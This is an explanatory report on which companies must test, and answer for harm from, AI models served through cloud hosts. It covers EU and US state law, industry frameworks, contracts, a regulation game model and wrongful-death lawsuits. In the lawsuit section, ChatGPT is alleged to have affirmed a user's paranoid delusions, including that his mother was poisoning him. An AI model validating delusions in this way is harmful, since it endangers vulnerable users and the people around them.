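The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes the Act's three main roles. A model provider develops a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, and puts it on the EU market. A system provider supplies an AI application, often built on such a model. A deployer uses an application under its own authority. OpenAI is the model provider for GPT-6 Astra. A bank that builds its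 own assistant on Astra is both system provider and deployer, while a bank that buys a finished assistant is normally only a deployer.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has to document how it trained and tested the model, and tell companies that build on it what the model can and can't do. If the model presents *systemic risk*, the provider also has to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission says these risks include threats to fundamental rights and safety, and loss of control over the model. The Act presumes that a model presents systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

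A voluntary Code of Practice turns these duties into detailed steps, and regulators presume that a company following it complies with the Act. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a developer that follows the Code must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It has to test the model with the tools and software that others may connect to it, and independent evaluators have a key role. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to restrict or withhold the model.

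The system provider's evaluation duties depend on what the application is for. If it is for a use listed as high-risk, such as assessing whether people can repay a loan, the provider must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout the system's life and declare that level in the instructions. The deployer has lighter duties, including following those instructions, supervising the system and watching for problems.

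The AI Act's accuracy rule wouldn't require the bank to measure how often its assistant misquotes a charge, because answering questions about fees isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Banking or consumer law might require it. The rule would apply if the bank used the same assistant to decide who gets a loan. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the rule suits AI agents, because accuracy requires a correct answer. Unlike a question about fees, a decision about which customers in debt deserve more time to pay may not have one.

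### How a company becomes a provider

A company can take on a provider's duties by changing what a system is for. Suppose a bank buys a general assistant and instructs it to assess loan applications. Under a 2026 amendment to the Act, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the original provider has to help it comply, including by sharing technical documents and known failure modes and giving access for testing. But the original provider can avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms, because it owes no help if it "clearly specified" that customers shouldn't adapt its system for high-risk uses.

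The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 are stricter about the vendor's own classification. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the guidelines treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer isn't enough if the same materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

The threshold for changing the model itself is much higher. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others, according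 to the law firm Freshfields. Microsoft also uses the one-third fraction to decide when to screen a model it has fine-tuned.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional and limits what the modifier must then document. Fine-tuning Astra on a few thousand old customer conversations would fall far below the threshold. The bank is far more likely to become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the system's instructions than to become the provider of a model by fine-tuning it.

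### A host that serves an unmodified model

The AI Act's duties for models fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A host such as Amazon doesn't train Astra, and it doesn't modify the model by serving it. Freshfields notes that a model can first reach the market through an API, a public catalogue or a cloud service. A model may therefore first become available in the EU through a host's catalogue, but this doesn't by itself make the host the provider. OpenAI almost certainly remains the provider of Astra, because the model carries its name and OpenAI released it before Bedrock made it generally available.

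The Act also sets duties for distributors, but these apply to AI systems, and a model on its own isn't a system. So a host that serves an unmodified model probably has no duty under the Act to evaluate it. That changes if the host builds a product with the model, as Microsoft does with Copilot, because the host then becomes a system provider.

A host should also check where the developer permits use of the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the original developer remains responsible when someone builds its model into a system for the EU market, unless it has explicitly excluded use in the EU. If it has, the downstream company becomes the model's provider. A bank that chose an open model with such an exclusion from a host's catalogue could take on documentation duties it can't fulfil, because it doesn't know how the developer trained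 the model.

EU law therefore doesn't clearly make anyone responsible for checking serving fidelity. OpenAI has to monitor a model with systemic risk after release, which could include checking how hosts run it. But OpenAI can't see the logs on Bedrock, and the Act doesn't clearly require Amazon to check this instead.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It covers *frontier models*, which take more than 10^26 operations to train, counting later fine-tuning by the developer. A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a *large frontier developer* and has further duties.

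California law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Smaller frontier developers publish a shorter report, on matters such as the model's intended uses. A company can break the law by hiding its tests or ignoring its own framework, but the law doesn't set a score that a model has to reach, so a company can comply with a weak framework.

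The act defines deployment as making a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Microsoft does this when it sells Astra to a bank. But the duties fall on frontier developers, and a company that has only hosted other companies' models isn't one.

The wording is less clear for a host that has also trained a frontier model. The act requires "a frontier developer" to publish a report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model", but that clause doesn't say the model must be its own. Read literally, it could require such a host to report on an OpenAI model. The rest of the act supports a narrower reading, which a court would probably prefer, because the framework behind those reports covers the developer's own models.

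Making a model available mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so OpenAI can give Microsoft an early copy to test without publishing a report. A public trial is harder to classify. If Microsoft tested an unreleased model on users of its search engine, as it did with GPT-4 in India, it could call the trial an evaluation even though the users would be members of the public.

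New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. The amended law uses the same thresholds as California's, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and mostly follows its definitions, so hosts are in the same position under both laws. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, though both states shorten the deadline to a day in an emergency.

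The following duties bear on a hosted product in December 2026:

| Duty | Company that has it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Document a general-purpose model and, if it has systemic risk, evaluate it (EU) | Model developer | In force since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI (EU) | System provider | In force since 2 August 2026 |
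| Achieve and declare accuracy for a stand-alone high-risk system (EU) | System provider | Begins 2 December 2027 |
| Publish a risk framework and summaries of assessments (California) | Large frontier developer | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Publish a risk framework and summaries of assessments (New York) | Large frontier developer | Begins 1 January 2027 |

Under the EU AI Act, developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. The accuracy rule for high-risk systems was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed it. Uses such as credit assessment now have until December 2027, according to National Law Review. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), days before the original deadline. The law firm Cobalt notes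 that the transparency duties still start in August 2026.

The European Commission can also run its own evaluations of general-purpose models. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how a provider must give the Commission access, how the Commission chooses independent experts and how it may impose a fine. Of the measures in these three laws, these evaluations come closest to an official check on a developer's claims.

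### One accountable party for each activity

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) tries to fill gaps like the one around hosts with its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), approved in May, which divides an AI product into five layers. The business layer covers the product's purpose and the rules of its industry. The information layer covers data and who may use it. Below these are the application, the platform that runs the model, and the supply of the model. Requirements pass down the layers, so a bank regulator's demand for records applies to the application and then to the platform.

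Each activity should have exactly one accountable party, which answers for the result. Another party may be responsible for doing the work, and others may support it. The table applies CoSAI's assignments to three evaluation tasks:

| Task | Layer | Accountable party |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether the model can carry out cyberattacks | Model supply | Model developer |
| Check that the hosted copy behaves like the tested model | Platform | Unclear: host or model developer |
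| Measure how often the bank's assistant gives unsupported answers | Application | Application developer, here the bank |

The developer is clearly responsible for the capability test. CoSAI lists capability assessment and red teaming of the model among the developer's duties, and the developer has the best access for both.

The framework does not clearly assign the fidelity check. CoSAI makes the host accountable for the computing infrastructure, and the model developer accountable for the model's safety systems and for keeping the model open to audit. A wrong prompt template could fall under either party's duties. In its list of evidence for each layer, CoSAI names both the host and the model developer as accountable for the platform. It also names two accountable parties for the information and application layers, which contradicts its own rule.

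The framework correctly assigns responsibility for unsupported answers when the bank builds the assistant itself. But when the product runs on a managed platform such as Foundry, CoSAI lists responsibility for the retrieved documents as "shared", although only the bank can tell which fee schedule is current.

CoSAI also makes the model developer accountable for content filtering and gives the host a supporting role. That doesn't fit Azure, where Microsoft runs the filters around OpenAI's models and OpenAI has no access to the hosted copies. A company can't sensibly be accountable for a filter it can't inspect or repair. A better rule would make whoever operates a component accountable for testing it. Amazon would then have to check the serving software for Astra on Bedrock, and Anthropic would have to check it for Claude on Foundry.

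CoSAI expects a model developer to supply model cards, bias evaluations and red-team results, and a cloud provider to supply a security audit report, a summary of penetration tests and commitments on how fast it responds to incidents. None of this evidence would have revealed that Azure was ignoring the reasoning setting for gpt-oss-120b. CoSAI also leaves penalties and remedies to laws and contracts, so a bank can't enforce the framework unless its suppliers agree to it.

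### Duties that follow information and capability

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* includes a checklist for frontier models that customers use through an API or a cloud platform. The checklist is for model providers, the companies that train the models. The organisation has also expanded its guidance to cover hosting services and application developers, with a particular focus on open models.

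Several items on the checklist need the host's cooperation. The provider should monitor the model after release for misuse and poor performance, tell its partners about significant incidents, and be ready to restrict, suspend or retire the model. OpenAI can do all of this on its own service, but on Bedrock, Amazon controls the accounts where the model runs, so Amazon would have to do the monitoring or give OpenAI enough information to do it. The provider's checklist is therefore also useful for deciding what a host and a developer should settle in their contract.

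A group based at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends a more flexible principle in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). Under this principle, an organisation should take on a risk task if it has enough information and capability to act constructively, if it has substantially more of these than others in the chain, or if it has the opportunity to develop that capability.

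Barrett and colleagues' approach handles serving fidelity better than CoSAI's layers do. Amazon knows when it changes its serving software and can reverse the change, so it should test. OpenAI knows how Astra should behave, so it should supply the expected results. The bank has real customer questions and should run some of them. The approach also counts the opportunity to develop a capability, so a host can't escape the duty by never building a test.

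The condition's weakness is that several companies can meet it at once, and each may expect another to act. CoSAI's rule prevents this when it names the right company. The two ideas work best together. The companies with the relevant information and capability should contribute, and a contract should then name the one responsible for the result.

### What the contracts require

A bank that rents a partner model such as Claude on Foundry has to accept the developer's commercial terms. Anthropic's terms require the customer to judge whether the model's answers suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. They also require the customer to warn its users that factual claims may be wrong, so a bank using Claude would have to tell people who ask about fees to check the answers.

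The hosts' terms are similar in spirit. All three large hosts also offer an *indemnity*, a promise to defend the customer and cover its costs if someone else brings a particular kind of claim. These indemnities concern intellectual property, mainly the claim that a model's output copies protected work. The clauses below are from 2025, and a bank should check them against the version attached to its own order, especially for models as new as Astra:

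| | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and testing | Customers must test their applications and fix unwanted behaviour | Customers should evaluate outputs for accuracy, with human review where appropriate | Outputs may be inaccurate, and the service isn't designed to meet customers' legal duties |
| Models under the host's indemnity | Copilot products and OpenAI models on Azure | Amazon's own listed services, such as its Nova models | Google's own listed services, such as Gemini |
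| How to keep the indemnity | Keep required filters on, instruct the model not to infringe, test for copied content and keep the report | Don't disable filters or ignore Amazon's instructions | Don't disable or ignore filters and source citations |

Microsoft's indemnity covered OpenAI's models, which made its terms the most useful for a bank that wanted one. Amazon's and Google's indemnities covered only their own services, so a customer using Claude through Bedrock had to rely on a separate promise from Anthropic, which was also limited to intellectual property.

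Microsoft also required the most work in return. The customer had to run tests designed to detect copied material, deal with any significant copying they revealed, and give Microsoft the results if someone made a claim. If the bank runs 500 prompts to see whether its assistant reproduces newspaper articles, it helps to secure a legal defence at Microsoft's expense, but it gets no such protection for testing whether the assistant misquotes fees, which is a much more likely problem for a bank.

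The accuracy clauses are partly reasonable, because Amazon can't know the bank's fees and so shouldn't guarantee that answers about them are correct. But the clauses don't distinguish errors in the bank's documents from errors caused by the host's software. A large customer could ask the host for a narrower promise to compare its copy of the model with the developer's reference after each change, share the result, and give notice before it alters the model or its settings. A small product maker will usually have to accept the standard terms.

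### How far each company can see

A contract assigns duties only between the companies that sign it. A bank may buy an assistant from a software firm that rents Astra from Microsoft, which has an agreement with OpenAI. The bank can demand test results from the software firm but has no contract with OpenAI, and it may not know which host the firm uses. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh called this limit the "accountability horizon" in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023).

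Warnings also get lost between companies. A warning about Astra would have to pass from OpenAI to Microsoft, then to the software firm and then to the bank. If each company passes on four warnings in five, about half reach the bank (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

Public records don't fully show who is responsible for testing. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used an automated search to collect more than 13,000 news articles, company posts and other documents, and mapped the links these described between about 9,700 organisations. They acknowledge that public documents omit private deals. A bank could use the map to see that Microsoft and OpenAI depend on each other, but not to find out which of them agreed to run which tests.

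The amended EU rule on high-risk systems gives a new provider a right to the original provider's help even if the two have no contract, though the original provider can weaken that right by excluding high-risk uses. Elsewhere, each company must use its own contract to require the next one to pass on warnings and test results.

### When a duty on one company reduces another's effort

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) argue in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that regulating the company closest to the customer can make the product less safe, even though that company knows how people use it. They study a game in which a developer acts first and a product maker then improves on the developer's work.

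In the simplest version, the developer raises the product's safety from zero to β₀, and the product maker raises it further to β₁. Revenue is r for each unit of final safety. The developer receives a share δ of it, and the product maker gets the rest. Each company's cost grows with the square of its own contribution, so each extra step costs more than the last. Their profits are:

Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

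Product maker: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. A regulator can require a minimum level of safety from either company or both. The companies either comply or leave the market, in which case neither earns anything.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, as in Laufer and colleagues' own examples, and the companies split the revenue equally. The results under three rules are:

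| Rule | Developer adds | Product maker adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Product maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Product maker must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.50, product maker 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the rule requires less safety than the companies would have provided without it. But it guarantees the developer a final safety level of 0.40 even if the developer does nothing. The developer saves its whole cost and gives up only a little revenue, so it stops investing. The product maker does more work and earns much less than it would without the rule, and the product is still less safe.

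Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this simple form has some weak rule with this effect, provided the two companies share the revenue. The effect disappears once the minimum is at or above the level the companies would have chosen without a rule, because a compliant product then can't fall below that level.

In the third row, a rule for both companies doubles the product's safety and raises both companies' profits, because the regulator's minimum lets each company rely on the other. They couldn't have reached this result with a promise alone. If the developer had invested 0.50 without a rule, the product maker would have earned more by stopping at 0.75 than by going on to 1.00, and the developer would have earned less than it did at the start.

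The result depends on treating safety as a single quantity to which both companies add. This fits jailbreak protection, where a strong filter can make up for weak refusals, but it fits poorly for the accuracy of a fee schedule, which no developer can correct, or an AI model's ability to design a weapon, which no bank can test. The analysis also leaves out the cloud host and assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, that everyone can measure safety, and that companies obey the rule.

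Laufer warns in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that his and his colleagues' model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. The laws in force in December 2026 are closer to regulating only the developer. California regulates developers, and the EU's duties for developers apply while most of its duties for high-risk applications don't. In a numerical example with three product makers, Laufer and colleagues find that regulating only the developer slightly improves safety in all three markets, while regulating both the developer and the product makers improves it more.

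Contracts may be more prone to the effect because they make customers responsible for testing. If OpenAI and Microsoft can count on every bank to check its assistant for harmful answers, they have somewhat less reason to do it themselves. They still have a reputational reason to test, since a failure that affects thousands of customers would damage them more than it would damage any single bank.

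### Independent audits and government tests

Under all of these arrangements, a company that tests a model it wants to sell still has a conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check developers' safety claims, with access to confidential records, staff and the model's internals. The paper compares this with financial auditing, in which a company opens its accounts to an auditor but not to the public.

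Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and assess the organisation as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and say the most advanced should reach the second soon. They acknowledge that the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

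The proposal deals well with changes after an audit. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions no longer apply, and automated checks would watch for changes in API behavior. For a hosted model, those conditions should include the serving software and settings. The proposal concentrates on developers, so its scope would have to expand to include hosts.

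An auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, limits on moving between jobs at auditors and developers, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The problem they describe is real, even though several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain from a larger market for audits.

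In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), Microsoft calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Developers would still run their own tests, and qualified outsiders would assess them, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. Governments could then impose safeguards or, in serious cases, restrict access to computing power.

This goes further than the laws in California and New York, which require disclosure but no official test. A government can also use secret information about weapons or cyberattacks, which a company doesn't have. A government's decision wouldn't come from a company that profits from the launch, unlike Microsoft's vote on the Deployment Safety Board.

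The objections to compulsory testing are mostly practical. An agency without enough experts could delay safe models or approve dangerous ones, and a developer might treat approval as proof that it need do no more. The criteria also have to be clear in advance. When the American government forced the suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak in June, it and Anthropic had no agreed standard for judging whether the jailbreak justified the suspension. Microsoft proposes that governments set safety standards and build on methods the industry already uses. That would save time, but it would give companies a large influence over the tests they have to pass.

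As a host, Microsoft would benefit from the arrangement because it could sell a government-examined model without repeating the examination. It also accepts that safety "cannot rest with model developers alone" and lists platform operators among the companies with their own view of the risks. A test before release can't cover what a platform operator does later, such as changing a filter or a reasoning setting. If governments make the pre-release test compulsory, they should also require hosts to check the copy they serve and report the result to the developer and customers.

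## Who answers when a hosted or jointly reviewed model causes harm

Laws that require a company to test a model don't compensate people the model injures. Those people usually have to sue, and they must choose between the product maker, the developer and the host, or sue all three. No court appears to have held a cloud host liable at trial for harm caused by another company's model. Two American lawsuits come closest to raising the question. The estate of Suzanne Adams is suing Microsoft, alleging that it approved an OpenAI model, and a mother in Florida sued Google, alleging that it supplied technology to a chatbot company.

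### What a claimant has to prove

The details vary between countries and American states, but most claims against a host would take one of four routes:

| Route | What the claimant has to prove | Role of the host's knowledge, control or approval |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The host owed the claimant care, was careless and so caused the harm | The host knew or should have known of the danger and could have reduced it. Its approval of the model may be evidence of both |
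| Defective design | An unsafe design caused the harm, and the host helped supply the product | Knowledge is unnecessary. Influence over the product or its distribution can make a company liable even if it didn't design it |
| Defective component | The host's part was defective and caused the harm, or the host helped build a part into the product in a way that made the product defective | Knowledge is unnecessary. Control over how the parts fit together can be decisive |
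| Contract | The host broke a promise to the claimant, who lost money as a result | Usually irrelevant, unless the contract mentions them |

Negligence depends most on what the host knew. Suppose Microsoft tests a model, finds that it encourages delusions in long conversations, and sells it unchanged. A claimant could use the test report to prove that Microsoft knew of the danger. If Microsoft had never run the test, the claimant would have to persuade the court that a careful host would have run it.

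Under the American doctrine of negligent undertaking, a company that takes on safety work for another can also owe a duty of care to the outsiders the work is meant to protect. An injured outsider can sue if careless work increased the danger, if the company took over a duty that the other company owed to outsiders, or if someone relied on the work. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes such a claim against OpenAI, and a host that reviews models before release could face one too.

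California's courts have dealt with similar claims about ordinary products. In 1969 an appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, because the magazine had given the shoes its seal of approval. But she had to prove carelessness, since the publisher had neither made nor supplied the shoes. In 1998 the state's Supreme Court rejected a claim against Dow Chemical by women with silicone breast implants. Dow Chemical had tested silicones for the company that made the implants, but the court considered this research too remote from the women's injuries. Approving a particular AI model for release is much closer to any later harm than general research is.

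A company can be liable for a defective design even if it was careful. In California, the claimant can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. Makers and sellers are both liable, and other companies sometimes are too, if they profited from the sale, were needed to bring the product to market, and could influence how others made or distributed it. In 2020 a California appeals court allowed such a claim against Amazon over a laptop battery that another company had sold on its website. Amazon had taken the payment, and had stored and shipped the battery. By the same reasoning, Microsoft is more exposed to liability for GPT-6 Astra, which it sells and runs, than for Claude on Foundry, which Anthropic runs.

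If the host's software makes a bank's assistant fail, the bank could sue the host for breach of contract without showing that the host knew of the fault. But the standard terms promise little about accuracy, and the bank's customers have no contract with the host. American courts also generally don't let strangers sue for negligence over a purely financial loss. So a customer who paid too much because of a wrong fee would normally claim against the bank. Air Canada tried to avoid a similar claim by arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024.

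### The Adams estate's case against OpenAI and Microsoft

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, lived with his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut. In early August 2025 he killed her and then himself. For months he had been talking to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, about his fear that people were watching him and trying to kill him.

Adams's executor, First County Bank, sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco on 11 December 2025, along with 20 unnamed OpenAI employees and investors. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that it was the first wrongful death suit over a chatbot to target Microsoft, and the first to link a chatbot to a homicide. The estate wants damages, including punitive damages, and an order requiring OpenAI to add safeguards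 to ChatGPT.

Some of the conversations are public because Soelberg posted videos of them. In these, ChatGPT tells him that he isn't mentally ill and agrees that people are conspiring against him. The estate alleges that ChatGPT also called his mother's printer a surveillance device and supported his belief that she had tried to poison him through the vents of his car. None of the public conversations are about killing his mother or himself. The estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full chat history, which could help either side.

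The estate blames these answers on OpenAI's design choices. It alleges that OpenAI told ChatGPT not to challenge users' false premises and to keep talking even when a conversation turned to self-harm or imminent harm to others. It also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google product in May 2024. The estate accuses Altman of personally overruling the safety team's objections, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025).

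The estate alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated". It also alleges that Microsoft "directly benefited" from the model's sale and is liable for foreseeable harm from a model it "endorsed and helped bring to market" (Insurance Journal, 2025). This wording resembles California's test for companies that didn't make a product but profited from it and helped bring it to market.

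In its GPT-4o system card, OpenAI thanks Microsoft's Bing and safety teams "for their partnership on safe deployment", which is evidence that Microsoft took some part in that work. It doesn't establish that those teams knew how long the tests had lasted, or that Microsoft could have stopped OpenAI's launch.

Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* reported the claim that Microsoft reviewed and signed off on GPT-4o before its release, but didn't specify whether it did so through the joint Deployment Safety Board, which would have been the obvious place. If it did, the board's files may show what its members knew about the testing and whether either company could veto the launch.

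The estate would have to show both that the approval was careless and that it contributed to Adams's death. For example, a longer review might have found that GPT-4o reinforced delusions, and Microsoft might then have insisted on changes. The claim would be weaker if several more months of testing would probably have missed the problem, or if OpenAI could have released the model in ChatGPT anyway. Adams had never used ChatGPT, so she can't have relied on Microsoft's approval herself, unlike the woman who bought the shoes. The companies could also argue that Soelberg's crime was his own act and that they couldn't have foreseen it.

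Neither company addressed the claims themselves when the estate filed its suit. OpenAI called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it was continuing to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress. A Microsoft representative declined to comment immediately. In another lawsuit, over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, OpenAI denied wrongdoing and argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, it argued that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

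On 3 February 2026 a judge ordered that the Adams case be coordinated with 11 others in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI and Altman supported coordination, while the Adams estate and Raine's father opposed it. The judge paused all 12 cases until a judge was appointed to manage them, so no defendant could continue challenging the claims in the meantime. The order didn't address whether the allegations were true or whether Microsoft could be liable, and no court appears to have ruled on either question by early December 2026.

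OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "a software-based service" in its filings in the coordinated cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If a court agrees and applies the rules for services, the estate may lose its product liability claims and have to prove negligence, in which case what Microsoft knew would matter even more.

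Soelberg's estate has brought a separate case, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, in federal court over his suicide. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause that case because of the coordinated ones, and he refused on 13 April 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported his reasoning that claims about missing warnings depend on which risks the defendants knew about, and that these may differ for suicide and for harm to others. A claimant against Microsoft could face a similar problem, because evidence that its reviewers worried about self-harm wouldn't necessarily prove that they expected violence against a user's family.

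At least one later suit also names Microsoft. Rita Chesterton, a 49-year-old from Pennsylvania, sued on 5 March 2026 over a mental health crisis she attributes to GPT-4o (Redmond, 2026, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*). She alleges both companies rushed the product to market without adequate safeguards. Redmond noted that Microsoft had members on the joint safety board and owned 27% of OpenAI. Ownership alone doesn't normally make a shareholder liable for a company's products, so Microsoft's part in the review is likely to matter more. Microsoft declined to comment.

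Most claimants have sued only OpenAI and Altman. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) states that Microsoft powers OpenAI's operations but doesn't name Microsoft as a defendant. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents the Adams estate, also left Microsoft out of seven lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Those suits are about what OpenAI did after it flagged the gunman's account, and Microsoft had no reported part in that decision.

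### Garcia v. Character Technologies and Google

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 she sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google. Google hadn't released the app, so she had to explain why Google should also be held responsible.

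Garcia argued mainly that Google had supplied components of the app. She alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, that the app's founders had built it on LaMDA, a Google language model, and that it "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips. She also argued that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute a defective product, citing internal Google reports on LaMDA's defects and research by Google employees into the dangers of such models.

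Judge Anne Conway let both arguments proceed on 21 May 2025. Rinkerman (2026) explains Conway's reasoning in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*. A component supplier can be liable if its part is defective and causes the harm, or if it substantially participates in integrating the part into a product and the integration makes the product defective. Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough for Google to be liable as a component manufacturer. To prove that Google aided another company's wrongdoing, Garcia would have needed to show a violation by Character Technologies, Google's knowledge of it, and substantial help from Google. Conway accepted that the internal reports, if they were as Garcia described, could support an inference that Google actually knew of the violation.

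Conway also had to decide whether an app that produces words can be a product. American courts generally don't treat ideas and expression as products. One court had dismissed a product liability claim over the video game *Mortal Kombat* because the alleged harm came from what the game expressed. Conway treated Character.AI as a product only for claims about defects in the app's design. She wasn't prepared at that stage to rule that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

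The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026 and kept most of its terms secret. No jury decided whether Google's technology was defective or whether it caused the boy's death. When Conway ruled, she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and her decision doesn't bind courts in California.

The ruling is only partly relevant to an ordinary cloud host. AWS didn't design Astra, and it normally has no internal research on the defects of a customer's app. But Garcia used Google's supply of chips to argue that Google had participated in building the app. If supplying the computers an app needs were enough, almost every cloud company would be a component manufacturer of every AI product it runs. That would go too far, because a company can supply something an app needs, such as electricity, without helping to design the app.

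A host faces more risk from the ruling when it does more than rent out computers. Its serving software or filters could be defective and cause harm, and its engineers may help a large customer connect a model to the customer's records. It would usually be harder to prove that a host aided wrongdoing. AWS might learn from repeated complaints that a customer's app is harming children, but it couldn't learn that from a system card warning that some jailbreaks succeed.

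### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

In the EU, an injured person will soon have a clearer route to compensation. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product even if customers only reach it through the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

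The claimant has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered a kind of damage the directive covers, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. As Blycha and colleagues point out, the court has to consider reasonably foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after its release.

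Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. A person in Chesterton's position could have a claim in the EU if doctors recognised her condition and she could prove that a defect in the product caused it.

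Suppose a pharmacy launches an assistant in January 2027 that uses Astra on Bedrock to answer questions about medicines. A customer with liver disease asks how many tablets she can take. The pharmacy's search finds the right leaflet, whose last page gives a lower limit for people with liver disease. A fault in Amazon's serving software drops that page, so the assistant gives her the normal limit. She takes too many tablets and ends up in hospital.

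Her injury is a covered loss. She could claim against the pharmacy, which built the assistant and put its name on it. She could probably also claim against Amazon as the maker of a defective component, because the pharmacy chose to include Bedrock in its product. OpenAI would have a good defence if its model had correctly used the text it received. If both the pharmacy and Amazon are liable, she can recover her whole loss from either, and they then have to settle between themselves who pays. Neither company can exclude its liability to her by contract.

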